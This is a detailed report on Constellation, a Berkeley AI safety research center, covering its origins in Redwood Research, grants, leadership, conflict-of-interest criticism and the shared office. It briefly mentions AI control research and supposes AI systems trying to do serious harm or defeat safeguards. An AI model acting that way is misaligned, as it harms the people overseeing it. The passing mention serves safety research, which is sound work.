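# The Constellation research center in Berkeley and its place in the AI safety network

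## What Constellation is and the organizations around it

Constellation is a nonprofit research center in downtown Berkeley, California, for people who work on the safety of advanced AI. Staff of other nonprofits, AI companies, universities and governments share its office, and Constellation runs fellowships and other programs in the same building. Its legal name is Constellation Institute, and it describes itself as an independent 501(c)(3), the American tax category for charities. The center began as a project of Redwood Research, a Berkeley AI safety nonprofit. Its main known funder has been Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker.

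AI safety researchers try to make AI systems behave as people intend, detect when they do not, and limit the damage the systems could do. Much of this work concerns "transformative AI", meaning systems that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Constellation says it wants to prevent a permanent loss of human control to AIs, mass deaths or human extinction, and entrenched, large-scale authoritarian rule.

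Early AI safety work dealt either with existing machines, such as self-driving cars, or with abstract theory about systems nobody had built. *Conceptual Research on Safe AI*, from the Carnegie Mellon research center CoRe Safe AI, describes how capable general models let researchers run experiments on questions they could previously only reason about. Experiments also made researchers more dependent on the companies that train the strongest models. Two of those companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, have their headquarters in San Francisco, a short train ride from Berkeley.

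The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which worked on the theory of advanced AI when hardly anyone else did, had settled in Berkeley by the early 2010s. The university later opened its own center for research on AI that serves human goals, and more groups followed. In an advertisement for a residency, Constellation compares this cluster to Silicon Valley. It tells founders who are deciding where to set up that organizations close to one another find hires and funders more easily, and that their people pick up knowledge that nobody writes down. The comparison is plausible, but Constellation offers no measurements to support it and is using it to promote a program that requires participants to be in the building at least three days a week. The comparison also explains only why an existing cluster keeps growing, not why this one is in Berkeley, which seems to be mostly an accident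 of who moved there first.

### Constellation in late 2026

According to Constellation, the center had seven floors and housed more than 25 organizations in November 2026. It says over 200 people attend each week. At the start of December 2026, Constellation's website listed 33 staff members, led by an interim chief executive.

Constellation divides its work into four strategies, which it calls mobilization, incubation, growth and convening. In *Talent Mobilization Lead* (2026), a job advertisement from April, Constellation says the AI safety field has too little capacity, capability and cooperation. Mobilization is supposed to add capacity by bringing in people, incubation and growth to add capability by building up organizations, and convening to improve cooperation between them.

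Mobilization means finding people and getting them into jobs where they could matter. In another advertisement, *Talent Mobilization Program Lead*, Constellation described a post whose holder would maintain job boards, advise people who are changing careers, introduce them personally to organizations that are hiring, and help place people from Constellation's own fellowships. Constellation still had to fill the post, so these duties are better evidence of what it intended than of a service already running at scale.

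Constellation also helps new organizations and projects get started. From January 2027, its Founders Residency is due to give three to six founding teams six months of desk space, a staff adviser and introductions to funders, but no money from Constellation itself. An earlier program, the three-month Generator Residency, is for people who build projects but aren't specialist researchers. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a directory of ways into the field compiled outside Constellation, traces two new programs to the Generator Residency: M3, a paid fellowship for senior security professionals, and the Longitude DC Intensive, for technical people who want to move into policy. Being listed in the directory doesn't show that a program is good.

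Growth is the same kind of help for organizations that already exist. Constellation's *General expression of interest*, an open call for job applicants, lists services including project management, advice on strategy and boards, and help with the press and government. This is the hardest of the four strategies to describe precisely. Constellation names no clients in the open call and refers to some programs by what look like working titles, so parts of what it describes may only have been planned. The staff list includes a program manager who works with existing teams as well as new founders. The "Shared Services" team mainly supports Constellation's own programs.

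Constellation's convening work brings together people who would not otherwise meet. Its Senior Briefings Program, for instance, invites decision-makers from outside the field to hear from safety researchers about AI risks. More routine events include a weekly seminar and occasional workshops, such as a day of technical talks for industry professionals in November 2025, which Constellation describes in *Network & Research*.

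The staff list gives a rather different picture of where the effort goes. Eight of the 33 people work on the research programs team, which supports Constellation's Astra Fellowship and the Anthropic and OpenAI fellowships. Fourteen, including an executive chef, handle finance, personnel, data, operations and the building. Five work on convening, under an interim director. Two are listed under a single heading for incubation, growth and talent mobilization. Headcount is a crude measure, since the fellowships also serve mobilization and the list would not include outside contractors. But from the list alone, one would probably describe Constellation as a shared office that manages fellowships and has some newer, smaller ventures attached.

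### The organizations around it

Redwood Research, founded in 2021, is best known for work on "AI control", which means ways to keep an AI system from doing serious harm even if it is trying to. Its staff remain prominent at Constellation. METR evaluates what AI models can do, especially how long and difficult a task they can finish without human help. It began as ARC Evals, a project of another Berkeley nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center.

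MIRI is older and more pessimistic than all of these. After years of mathematical research, it concluded that a solution was unlikely to arrive in time, and it now publicly argues for a halt to the race toward superhuman AI. Lightcone Infrastructure runs LessWrong, the forum where much of the field's informal debate takes place, and Lighthaven, an event venue in Berkeley. FAR.AI is a research nonprofit that also organizes workshops and runs a shared office in the city, which makes it the closest local equivalent to Constellation.

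The frontier labs are the companies that build the most capable models, mainly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Many safety researchers regard the labs' products as the source of the danger, but the labs employ a large share of those researchers. Lab staff also advise fellows at Constellation and work alongside its members.

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, distributes money that comes mostly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. One of its teams works to increase the number of capable people trying to prevent global catastrophes. Asya Bergal, a member of that team, wrote in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026) that it gave more than $150 million in 2025, and she named Constellation as one of its biggest grantees.

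People often move between these organizations. Constellation's interim chief executive, Nicole Ross, used to work at Coefficient Giving. Joe Carlsmith, a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, left after almost seven years to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude, and explained the move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). Such moves are normal in a small field and need not be improper, but they mean that a funder, an employer and a supposedly outside judge of Constellation's work may be former colleagues.

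### Effective altruism and the rationalist community

Many people in these organizations came to AI safety through one of two communities. Effective altruism is a movement that dates from around 2010. Its members try to work out, using evidence and argument, how to do the most good with their money and careers. The movement focused largely on global poverty at first, but a substantial part of it came to believe that preventing catastrophes, above all from AI, would do more good. The rationalist community grew up around LessWrong and the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI. Its members share an interest in reasoning well, and they were worrying about AI long before most computer scientists were. In Berkeley the two communities overlap heavily, through friendships and shared houses as well as work.

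A survey that Open Philanthropy ran in 2023 gives some idea of their influence. Respondents, who were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, named the four things that had most influenced their careers. Bergal reports that of 329 respondents, 25% named a university group and 20% named 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization that came out of effective altruism. Another 12% named the movement's conferences, and 11% named Yudkowsky's writing. The figures probably overstate how common this background is in the whole field, because Open Philanthropy chose whom to survey and ran the survey partly to evaluate its own grants. They are likely to be more accurate for the circle from which Constellation draws its users and funders.

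This background matters when reading both praise and criticism of Constellation. Its sharpest critics tend to come from the same communities as its staff, so they know a good deal about it but often have their own history with the people involved.

### What there is to find out, and from whom

Most of what Constellation does is on record, including who uses the office, which programs exist and who funds it. It is harder to establish whether Constellation changes careers. A former fellow who now works at Anthropic might have been hired there anyway, since the fellowship selects people whom employers would want. Nobody can directly observe what would have happened to the same person without Constellation. Its effect on research is even harder to establish, because ideas have many sources and can't be traced through employment records. That influence could also be harmful if people who eat lunch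 together pick up one another's mistakes.

Constellation itself provides more information about the center than any other source. It can be trusted on simple facts such as the length of a program or the names of its staff, where a false statement would be easy to catch. Its claims about its effects need more care. For example, in *Network & Research* it says that some papers exist only because their authors met at the center, and it shows four papers below that sentence without indicating which of them, if any, it means.

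In its advertisement for a talent lead, Constellation reported that dozens of past participants had gone on to safety roles at METR, Redwood Research, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the American and British government institutes. *Constellation Research Center*, an entry in Idealist's nonprofit directory, lists the same employers, and *Constellation Institute, Inc*, a fundraising profile on the donation site Every.org, includes a looser version of the claim. Both are Constellation's descriptions of itself, so they add little support. The claim also doesn't include the total number of participants, so "dozens" could be most of them or a small minority.

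Participants' testimonials vary widely in their value as evidence. Aryan Bhatt calls Constellation the place with the highest density of AI safety talent in the world, but Bhatt works for Redwood Research, the organization that created it. Alex Mallen, also at Redwood, makes a more useful statement in Constellation's *Programs*, saying that without the visiting fellowship, Mallen would probably not have moved to Berkeley permanently or got the Redwood job, at least not within the following year. This directly addresses what difference the program made, but it is still one person's guess, and Constellation chose to publish it. The testimonials also come from a small pool of people. Gabe Wu, now at OpenAI, praises a four-week program on Constellation's website and also appears in Bergal's article as an example of someone whose career such programs shaped.

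Funders know more than outsiders do, but they also have a stake. *Constellation General Support* is good evidence that Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $3.2 million, since the funder had no obvious reason to misstate the amount. But "general support" leaves the recipient free to decide how to spend the money, and the record contains nothing about results. Bergal is open about wanting more people to take up the work her team funds, and she discusses ways that work could do harm. Her remark that Constellation has "huge potential to be impactful" is a forecast, which she made while encouraging readers to consider its vacant chief executive position.

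Forum posts, mostly on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, are the source of much of what no organization would publish about itself, such as complaints about who gets access or about pressure to agree with senior people. Some posts are anonymous, which protects writers who may need a job or a grant from the people they criticize, but also prevents readers from checking whether the writer was there. Posts deserve more weight when they describe particular events, and still more when the people they criticize reply under their own names and concede the facts.

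## Founding, funding and governance

Constellation began as an office that Redwood Research ran as a project, and only later became an organization. The office housed Redwood's staff and people from other groups worried about the same AI risks. Its exact opening date is unclear, but people were probably working there by 2022, since Redwood, which started in 2021, spent part of a 2022 grant on it.

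*Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* (2023), a post by an anonymous group calling itself Omega, reports that by March 2023 the office covered about 30,000 square feet and its users included staff of Open Philanthropy, OpenAI, the Alignment Research Center and the Centre for Effective Altruism. The post mainly criticizes Redwood's research and management, but it is also the fullest early account of how Redwood paid for Constellation. Omega thought Redwood ran the office partly to build relationships with researchers at the AI companies, and that Redwood therefore felt less need for a public reputation. That is plausible given who used the office, but it is a critic's interpretation.

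Nate Thomas, a physicist by training, was Redwood's chief executive at the time. Bill Zito helped run Constellation. He said so in a comment on Omega's post and invited people to send feedback to a Redwood email address.

### A separate charity

Redwood turned Constellation into a separate legal entity in 2023. It transferred about $4.3 million to the new entity, consisting of grant money that Redwood could spend only on Constellation, plus other assets that went with the program. Cause IQ, a commercial database of American nonprofits, lists the entity under an earlier name, Constellation Research Center, with the same tax number that Constellation Institute uses now.

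Constellation seems to have become independent of Redwood Research Group in stages. Cause IQ describes the new charity as a "subordinate" of Redwood, which indicates a formal tie but not how much control Redwood had in practice. The charity got its own tax-exempt ruling in January 2024, according to *Constellation Institute, Inc*, a profile by Holdings, a company that sells banking services to nonprofits. Holdings also gives 2024 as the founding year, apparently based on the date of the ruling. Open Philanthropy changed its description of Constellation over the same period, from a project of Redwood on its page for a June 2023 grant, *Constellation*, to an independent research center on its page for a later grant.

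Neither side seems to have explained the split publicly. It let donors fund Constellation directly rather than through a research organization, and see what Constellation cost.

On February 5, 2025, Cause IQ listed the new charity's California registration as delinquent. The state says an organization with that status may not operate or raise money for charitable purposes. Charities usually become delinquent because of late or incomplete filings, and the status isn't evidence that anyone misused money. It may well have changed since.

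### Leadership and board

Thomas moved with the program from Redwood Research to Constellation. According to *Nate Thomas*, an undated Redwood staff profile, he led Redwood for two years and then became chief executive of Constellation, while also chairing Redwood's board. Such overlap is common when one nonprofit grows out of another, and it probably made the handover easier. But it also means that Constellation was more independent in its legal status than in its leadership.

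Thomas has since left the post. *Nate Thomas*, a profile on the organization-chart site The Org, lists Thomas as a former chief executive and now "Founder & Advisor". By February 2026 Constellation listed Nicole Ross as interim chief executive, and it still did at the start of December. Ross had previously led Constellation's convening team, and before that had worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity evaluator GiveWell and Coefficient Giving.

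Thomas stepped down before February 2026, but there appears to be no public account of exactly when or why. An interim appointment of at least ten months is fairly long for an organization of this size. Constellation may have struggled to find a permanent leader or been willing to wait for the right one.

Constellation has had at least one other leadership structure. In *Chief Operating Officer*, an undated job advertisement, it sought someone to report to its president, manage a team of ten, and work with the president and chief executive on strategy. The staff page now lists neither a president nor a chief operating officer. The biography of the director of business operations still mentions working with "the President", but this may be old text.

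Constellation's staff page doesn't list a board of directors. American charities have to name their directors in Form 990, a public annual tax return, so the names should be available there, but Constellation could easily publish them where people would look. A board hires and dismisses the chief executive and is supposed to deal with conflicts of interest. Constellation's main funder had staff working in the building, so it matters whether anyone from that funder also sits on the board.

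### The grants

Most of the traceable money came through Open Philanthropy. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, publishes its own record of grants that Open Philanthropy recommended. The two records largely agree, except that Good Ventures' *Constellation* dates the first office grant to May 2023, while Open Philanthropy dates it to June.

The largest award to Constellation was two grants totaling $16.75 million (Open Philanthropy, *Constellation programmatic activities and operating expenses*). Good Ventures dates the grants to June 2024.

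| Date | Amount | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 to early 2023 | About $7 million | Constellation's share of roughly $21 million given to Redwood | *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* |
| June 2023 | $3 million | The Berkeley office | Open Philanthropy |
| After June 2023 | $3.2 million | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| June 2024 | $16.75 million | Programs and related operating costs (two grants) | Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures |

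These add up to about $30 million, of which nearly $23 million went to Constellation by name. The first row is the least certain. Omega counted $20 million to Redwood from Open Philanthropy and $1.27 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another backer of work on catastrophic risks. It estimated that one third of this went to Constellation. Thomas gave the same share in a comment, arguing that the whole sum should not be treated as research money. The critics and the chief executive therefore agreed on the share, but only as a round fraction.

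The $3.2 million grant has no date on Open Philanthropy's page. The page mentions the earlier June 2023 grant but not the much larger ones of June 2024, so the $3.2 million grant was probably made between those dates.

Open Philanthropy's $3.2 million in 2023 paid for a place to work. Its 2024 grants were more than five times as large and covered research, workshops on AI alignment, residencies and fellowships. Open Philanthropy listed the 2023 funding under risks from advanced AI and the 2024 grants under its work to build up the community of people trying to prevent global catastrophes, which may mean that different staff assessed them.

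The table leaves out Redwood's $4.3 million transfer to Constellation because including it would probably count some money twice. Constellation reported about $4.9 million in contributions on its 2023 return. If that figure includes the transfer, as it seems to, only about $550,000 came from anyone else, so Constellation can't have recorded the $3 million office grant as a separate donation that year. Open Philanthropy most likely paid the grant to Redwood, which passed on whatever it hadn't yet spent.

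The same return shows total revenue of $5.96 million, spending of $2.81 million and 13 employees. The charity was new and may not have operated for the full twelve months, so the return isn't a good guide to Constellation's normal annual costs. About $1.06 million of the revenue came from "program services", the category for what a charity earns by selling services. Most of that was probably payments for desks.

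Holdings gives higher figures, $13.1 million in revenue and $18.3 million in assets, but doesn't state the year. They appear to be for 2024, but the revenue is less than the two June 2024 grants combined, so either the revenue is from another year or Constellation didn't record all of the grant money at once.

The $30 million also leaves out anything Constellation received in 2025 or 2026, gifts from smaller donors, desk fees, and any income from the fellowships it runs for companies. The missing grants could be large, since Bergal counted Constellation among her team's biggest grantees, but she gave no figure.

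Redwood had tried to rely less on Open Philanthropy. The FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, awarded it $6.6 million, but FTX collapsed in November 2022 and Redwood never received the money. By Omega's count, Open Philanthropy provided about 94% of Redwood's funding, a share the FTX grant would have reduced to about 72%.

### A funder with desks in the building

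Open Philanthropy helped pay for Constellation's office through grants and was also a customer. On the page for the office grant, Open Philanthropy disclosed that some of its staff worked at Constellation, and Omega reported that it paid Redwood for the space.

Suppose a grantmaker who works at Constellation has to recommend whether it should get another $3 million. They know whether the building is full, which visitors are doing good work and what the staff complain about, most of which they would not learn from an application. But they are also judging their own workplace. Turning down the grant could mean having to find another office, and would certainly make things awkward with the people they see at work. There is no evidence that such worries affected any particular decision, but a funder would normally want the person deciding not to have them.

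Open Philanthropy's payment for its desks solves part of the problem, since otherwise Constellation would be giving its funder free office space. It also makes Constellation's finances harder to interpret. Desk fees from most tenants are money earned from satisfied users, but Open Philanthropy's fees are a second payment from the organization that already provides most of the grants.

The amounts were probably modest by comparison. If Constellation's accountants recorded desk fees as program services, Open Philanthropy paid the new charity at most $1.06 million in 2023, and other tenants presumably paid some of that. Payments to Redwood before the split would be additional.

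### The Omega critique

Omega planned a series on AI safety organizations that received more than $10 million a year, starting with Redwood. Two technical AI safety researchers, one with more than four years' experience and one junior, wrote the Redwood post with other people who had spent time in the Bay Area community. They wrote that signing their names would be professionally unwise, and warned readers not to assume that they were unbiased or had nothing to gain.

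They relied mostly on public records for facts about money and publications. Their information on working conditions came from conversations with current and former Redwood staff and with people who had spent time at Constellation, most of whom readers can't identify. They sent Redwood a draft and accepted corrections before publishing. The work took at least 50 hours, and one author later said that with more time they would also have shown the final version to readers outside Redwood.

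*Against Anonymous Hit Pieces*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to Omega's anonymity. It accepts anonymous criticism for whistleblowing and very sensitive subjects, but argues that people should be able to face their accusers, and asks Omega to disclose its own funding, affiliations and conflicts of interest. The request is fair, since Omega's authors accuse others of having conflicts, but in a field this small an honest answer might well have ended their anonymity.

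The authors recorded their corrections to the post in a public, dated log. Two of the corrections affect how far to trust the post. The authors withdrew one complaint about personal behavior after the person who had supplied it said the incident hadn't happened at Constellation. (The post's other complaints, about comfort in the office and pressure to defer to senior people, are separate from its argument about money.) They also qualified a claim that Redwood had received far more than any other nonprofit lab Open Philanthropy funded, after a commenter pointed out that Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when OpenAI was a nonprofit. The author who replied hadn't known that OpenAI had ever been a nonprofit. This is a surprising gap for someone comparing the funding of AI labs, but the authors fixed the error within days.

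The post lists several personal and board ties between Redwood and Open Philanthropy. Two members of Redwood's leadership were, or had been, in relationships with an Open Philanthropy grantmaker. A Redwood board member was married to a different grantmaker there. One of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives sat on Redwood's board. The list is probably accurate, since Redwood had read a draft, the forum discussion was long and argumentative, and none of the logged corrections changed the list.

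### Did the ties weaken scrutiny?

Ties like these create a conflict of interest even if everyone behaves well, because the term refers to the pressure on a decision, not its outcome. Omega suggested that poorly controlled conflicts might partly explain why Redwood, a young organization, got so much money. Redwood received $10 million from Open Philanthropy in 2021, when it had little to show beyond its founders' reputations, and another $10 million in 2022.

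Omega argued that Redwood's funding was too high by comparing it with that of the university's AI center in Berkeley, which had about $3 million a year from all sources. Omega estimated that Redwood had 3.5 times as much funding and judged that its research wasn't 3.5 times as good. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Redwood's total includes the third that paid for Constellation. Without the office, the multiple is about 2.3. Omega also acknowledged that the two groups had similar numbers of people working on extreme risks from AI, since only about half of the university center's researchers worked on them.

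Omega later estimated that Redwood could have produced research at least as good for $4 million to $8 million over two years, instead of about $14 million. It blamed a lack of senior researchers and a habit of expanding projects too early. Thomas conceded that output had been too low and that management had not been solid enough, but disagreed with other parts of the post. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who advised Redwood, defended the choice of an ambitious project that failed, arguing that almost any such failure looks predictable afterwards.

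Even if Redwood got too much money, its ties to Open Philanthropy may not be the reason. Before FTX collapsed, many people in effective altruism thought the movement had more money than good projects to spend it on, so funders may have been generous to strangers too. Another commenter, who had worked with animal charities, suspected that funders examined AI safety groups less closely in general. If so, Redwood would have raised money easily even without knowing anyone at Open Philanthropy.

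Another defense concerned the board seat. One commenter argued that funders often sit on the boards of organizations they support, and that doing so is responsible. After FTX collapsed, its investors faced criticism for not having had board seats. The argument has some merit, because a director can see the accounts, question the chief executive and notice trouble early. But an investor on a company's board is protecting their own money, while a foundation executive on a grantee's board owes loyalty to the grantee and also helps run the organization that decides on its next grant. People handle such double roles by staying out of the grant decision, and it isn't publicly known whether that happened here. The defense also doesn't apply to the marriage or the other relationships, which are harder to justify as oversight.

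Close contact can also make a funder better informed. Omega itself observed that Open Philanthropy knew Redwood's plans and current thinking through the board, personal connections and the shared office. Much of Redwood's research was unpublished, so an outside reviewer would have missed a good deal of it. This is probably the best argument for the arrangement. But the people with personal ties don't need to make the decision themselves, since they could tell a colleague what they know and let the colleague decide. Omega also saw a drawback in close contact, which is that an organization that can explain itself to its main funder in person has less reason to write things down for anyone else.

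In the comments under the post, Neel Nanda, an AI researcher who said he liked Constellation, doubted that Open Philanthropy would have given much more to other groups if Redwood hadn't existed, because it was limited more by time to assess grants than by money. Steinhardt replied that Redwood used up that time too, and probably more of it than most grantees because of the board connection. He was glad that Redwood existed but disappointed that Open Philanthropy hadn't funded some academics who seemed to be obvious choices.

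An Open Philanthropy grantmaker then replied that Steinhardt had sent a list of such academics in November and December 2022. The grantmaker had been busy with applicants who had lost FTX money, had not rejected anyone on the list, and admitted that it would have been right to contact at least a few of them by February. Steinhardt wasn't neutral, having advised Redwood and received an Open Philanthropy grant for a university lab, but the grantmaker confirmed the facts. They suggest that insiders can benefit without anyone favoring a friend, if grantmakers deal first with organizations they already know and everyone else waits to be contacted.

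Omega's stronger claim is that the conflicts of interest changed how much Redwood received. One commenter asked whether the relationships existed when Open Philanthropy made the grants, and whether the grantmakers involved could influence the grants. Nobody appears to have answered these questions, which would settle the claim. Another commenter noticed that Redwood's response did not address the conflicts at all. Open Philanthropy's grant pages describe amounts and purposes but not who took part in a decision or who stayed out of it. On this evidence, the conflicts were real and Omega was right to raise them, but the stronger claim is only a reasonable suspicion.

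The suspicion is even weaker for Constellation, because Omega's list covers Redwood's leaders and board as they were in early 2023, and most of the money given to Constellation by name came after the split. The shared office is the one tie that clearly continued.

Omega had promised a further post on Constellation and Open Philanthropy. Zito said that Constellation would wait for it before replying in detail, and Omega agreed to send a draft. The post seems never to have appeared. Omega's LessWrong account has only three posts: an introduction to the series, the piece on Redwood and one on Conjecture, another AI safety organization. After the Conjecture piece, Omega said that Anthropic would be next. *Omega's Shortform*, a note on the Effective Altruism Forum by one of Omega's authors, mentioned a short break from writing criticisms and described the hostile reception of the Conjecture piece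 as hard to take. Omega had also struggled to recruit technical contributors for unpaid, anonymous work that was likely to annoy people. Any of this could explain why the series stopped. The conflict-of-interest argument remained a list of ties and a few sentences of inference, and Constellation never had to give its fuller reply.

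## The shared office and the people who use it

Like a commercial coworking space, Constellation's office has desks, meeting rooms and free snacks, but nobody can rent a place in it. Constellation chooses whom to admit, partly based on what they might offer the people already there.

### How people get in

Constellation gives selected teams and individuals who work on AI safety ongoing access to its shared office. Other people come for short visits, or for three to six months as visiting fellows. Participants in the center's other programs, including the fellowships it runs for Anthropic and OpenAI, also work there.

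Constellation's terms are clearest for visiting fellows. In *Visiting Fellowship*, it invites applications from anyone who works full time on AI safety, and it accepts a new group each quarter. Fellows can enter the office at any hour and get lunch and dinner every weekday. Constellation also covers their travel and their housing in Berkeley, but normally pays no stipend. It expects them to be in the office at least three days a week on average. Nobody can be a fellow for more than six months in any two years.

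In an earlier announcement on LessWrong, Constellation described the fellowship as an opportunity to work from the office, not a job or a mentorship program. The ideal applicant already had funding, and either had a mentor or could direct their own research. These criteria favor people who already have the backing of an employer or funder.

Constellation says much less about ongoing membership. It doesn't appear to publish criteria, prices or an application form. *Program Manager, Hosting*, an advertisement for someone to manage visitors and members, gives the best description of how it selects people. The manager was to seek out promising people directly and through contacts at important organizations, consider those who asked to come, and judge the quality and technical depth of people's research. Constellation has also described a framework that sets the terms on which individuals and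 teams take part, but those terms don't seem to be public.

A desk at Constellation is a professional advantage, which is why Omega called Redwood a gatekeeper for running the office. Some discretion over who gets in is reasonable, because people talk more freely when they trust those around them, and an office that admitted everyone interested in AI would soon be full. But without published criteria, someone whom Constellation turns down can't easily tell whether the building was full, their work was weak or they didn't know the right people.

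### Meals and other ways of meeting

Guests sign in at kiosks, according to *Operations Generalist*, another Constellation job advertisement. Porters restock the snacks and clear the dishes, and staff track how much people use the desks and meeting rooms. Visiting fellows set their own hours and have no compulsory activities.

People at Constellation get to know each other largely over meals. Its executive chef, Brian Starkey, spent more than 20 years in Bay Area restaurants. Catered food saves researchers a trip outside and lets them eat with people from other organizations whom they would otherwise have no particular reason to call. Jaime Sevilla, who directs Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, says every lunch there leads to rich discussions about AI's future. Constellation quotes him on its home page, and "every" is probably an exaggeration.

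The case for an office over a conference is that people keep seeing each other. Two researchers who disagree at lunch on Monday can resume the argument on Thursday, after one of them has run an experiment. Constellation also has a shared chat workspace on Slack, and its staff introduce people they think should meet.

Constellation hopes the shared office will lead to several kinds of cooperation. The least demanding is getting to know people who might be useful later. Members might also exchange ideas, advise each other or work on a project together, and organizations might divide up work to avoid duplicating it. Dividing up work would probably be the most valuable, but outsiders are least likely to notice it because its main result is that someone decides not to start a project. Constellation publishes no figures on how often any of these happen.

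For a long time Constellation seems to have left much of this to chance. In the job posting *Program Manager, Community*, it sought someone to improve the workspace, meals, Slack and general culture, and admitted that this area had received little attention for a year or more and had never had a dedicated owner. The new manager's possible tasks included building systems to measure whether members were satisfied and whether Constellation made any difference to them. Employers have some reason to tell applicants that there is a lot left to do, but the admission is unflattering, and it concerns the mechanism that Constellation usually gives as its reason for having an office.

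Constellation has since given user experience more attention. In *Program Coordinator (UX)*, apparently a later job advertisement, it sought someone to spend time with members and improve their experience. Rachel Weinberg, a senior program manager, now works on user experience as well as events.

### Events and briefings

Constellation also holds more formal events, including a weekly seminar where guest speakers cover technical research, governance and security. In August 2024 it held a Frontier AI Policy Workshop, where participants spent several days discussing memos and presentations on how to design AI policy. Constellation's *Network & Research* briefly describes both but doesn't give attendance figures or outcomes. The events staff also organize retreats.

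Ada Lin, who runs the Senior Briefings Program for decision-makers from outside the field, spent more than a decade in civil rights litigation and policy. Iris Liao, who helps arrange the visits, was a litigator in San Francisco. Constellation seems to have hired them for their skill with officials and executives, and to rely on researchers for the technical content.

One good briefing could matter more than a year of lunches if the visitor can change a law or a company's policy. It is hard to tell whether this has happened because Constellation doesn't publicly identify the visitors or the researchers who brief them. Such visitors may only be willing to come if their visits are private. The program also brings them to a building where most people already think advanced AI could be catastrophic. Constellation is open about this purpose, but a visitor who wanted to know how much experts disagree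 would need to hold some meetings elsewhere. Weinberg, who is on Constellation's staff, has experience bringing together people who disagree, having founded The Curve, a conference for people with conflicting views about AI.

### How large the office is

In a hiring post that probably dates from late 2021, Redwood Research described Constellation as a shared office for "longtermist" organizations, meaning ones that give great weight to the long-run future. The post listed three outside organizations whose people often worked there: the Alignment Research Center, MIRI and Open Philanthropy. By June 2023, people from roughly 20 organizations were using the office, according to *Constellation — Coworking Space*, Open Philanthropy's record of its grant for the building.

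Most later figures come from Constellation's own job advertisements, including *Senior Business Operations Generalist*, *Facilities Coordinator / Facilities Specialist* and two versions of *Site Operations Lead*. One version lists four floors and the other five. Few of the advertisements are dated, so the order of some rows below is a guess.

| Date | Space | People | Organizations | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
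| March 2023 | About 30,000 square feet | Not given | Not given | Omega |
| June 2023 | Not given | Not given | Roughly 20 | Open Philanthropy |
| 2024 or later | Four floors, then five | Over 100 a week | Dozens | Constellation |
| Undated | Not given | Over 200 a week | Dozens | Constellation |
| First half of 2026 | Not given | Over 250 a week | Dozens | Constellation |
| Undated | Five floors | 200 to 400 a day | Not given | Constellation |
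| November 2026 | Seven floors | Over 200 a week | More than 25 | Constellation |

The office has clearly grown, and weekly attendance has probably at least doubled since Constellation was advertising "over 100". However, the latest weekly figure is lower than the one from early 2026, even though the office had added floors since. Attendance may have fallen, but Constellation more likely reused an old figure of more than 200, which would still be true if attendance had risen.

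The daily figure is harder to reconcile with the others. If everyone came three days out of five, as Constellation expects of visiting fellows, 200 people a day would mean about 330 different people a week, and 400 a day would mean about 670. The daily figure comes from an advertisement for a job looking after the building, so it may count everyone who entered, including staff and event guests, while the weekly figures may cover only regular users. Constellation doesn't define either count, though it could presumably explain the difference using its sign-in and badge records.

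Many of the people in the office at any given time are there temporarily. Constellation says it hosted over 100 visiting fellows in 2024, each for at least three months. If their stays were spread evenly over the year and lasted three to six months, 25 to 50 fellows were there at once. Constellation reported at the time that a little over 100 people used the office each week, so visiting fellows may have been a quarter to a half of them. It also says that hundreds of other researchers make shorter visits each year.

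### Which organizations work there

There is no usable public list of members. The network page has a section for people and organizations, but its entries are at least partly unfinished template text. One lists a "James Smith" whose job is "Job Title", and another dates Redwood's membership to 2025, which can't be right because Redwood created the office. OpenAI has an entry in the same format, but given these errors, it is not evidence that OpenAI is a member.

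Besides Redwood, the organizations that had people at Constellation at some point by early 2023 include the Alignment Research Center, MIRI, Open Philanthropy, OpenAI and the Centre for Effective Altruism. ARC Evals, now METR, used the office while it was getting started. The team behind Atlas, a program that recruits and develops young people, also worked there, according to Omega. Some of these organizations may have moved out since.

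The main evidence about more recent users comes from testimonials that Constellation publishes. They are by Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts how AI will develop; Lionel Levine, a mathematics professor at Cornell University; Sevilla; and staff at Redwood. The testimonials show that these people spent time in the building, but not that they still come or that their employers have desks there.

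*Open Thread 406*, an autumn 2025 post on Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular with rationalists, describes Constellation as an office building that hosts much of the Bay Area's AI safety community. The description comes from a notice about job openings at Constellation, not a count, but the blog's author is close enough to that community for it to carry some weight. FAR.AI has its own shared office in Berkeley, so Constellation does not host the whole community.

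There is even less information about staff of frontier labs. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, says that talking to safety researchers at Constellation was an essential part of forming his views on the dangers of AI and on which research to prioritize. Constellation does not say whether Marks already worked at Anthropic at the time or how he came to use the office. Employees of AI companies can also apply to be visiting fellows on the same published terms as everyone else.

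The terms for lab staff who use the office in other ways aren't public. It is unclear whether the companies pay for desks, how many of their employees come, or whether those employees can use every floor. The same is true of government staff. Constellation says that people from governments use the office, but it names the American and British AI institutes only as places where past participants have found jobs.

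### What companies and nonprofits get from each other

A safety researcher at a frontier lab mostly discusses plans with coworkers, who may own shares in the company. At Constellation, they can also describe a safeguard to someone from Redwood whose job is to think about how an AI system might defeat it. A flaw found over lunch is much easier to deal with than one found after the company has come to depend on the safeguard. Labs can also get to know potential hires over months and see how they think, instead of relying on a few interviews.

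Nonprofit researchers often have plenty of freedom to criticize but little experience of how companies train and run their strongest models. Someone from a lab can tell them that a proposed monitoring method would slow a product too much, or that the problem they are studying disappeared two models ago. Academics can benefit similarly, since universities rarely have models that large to work with.

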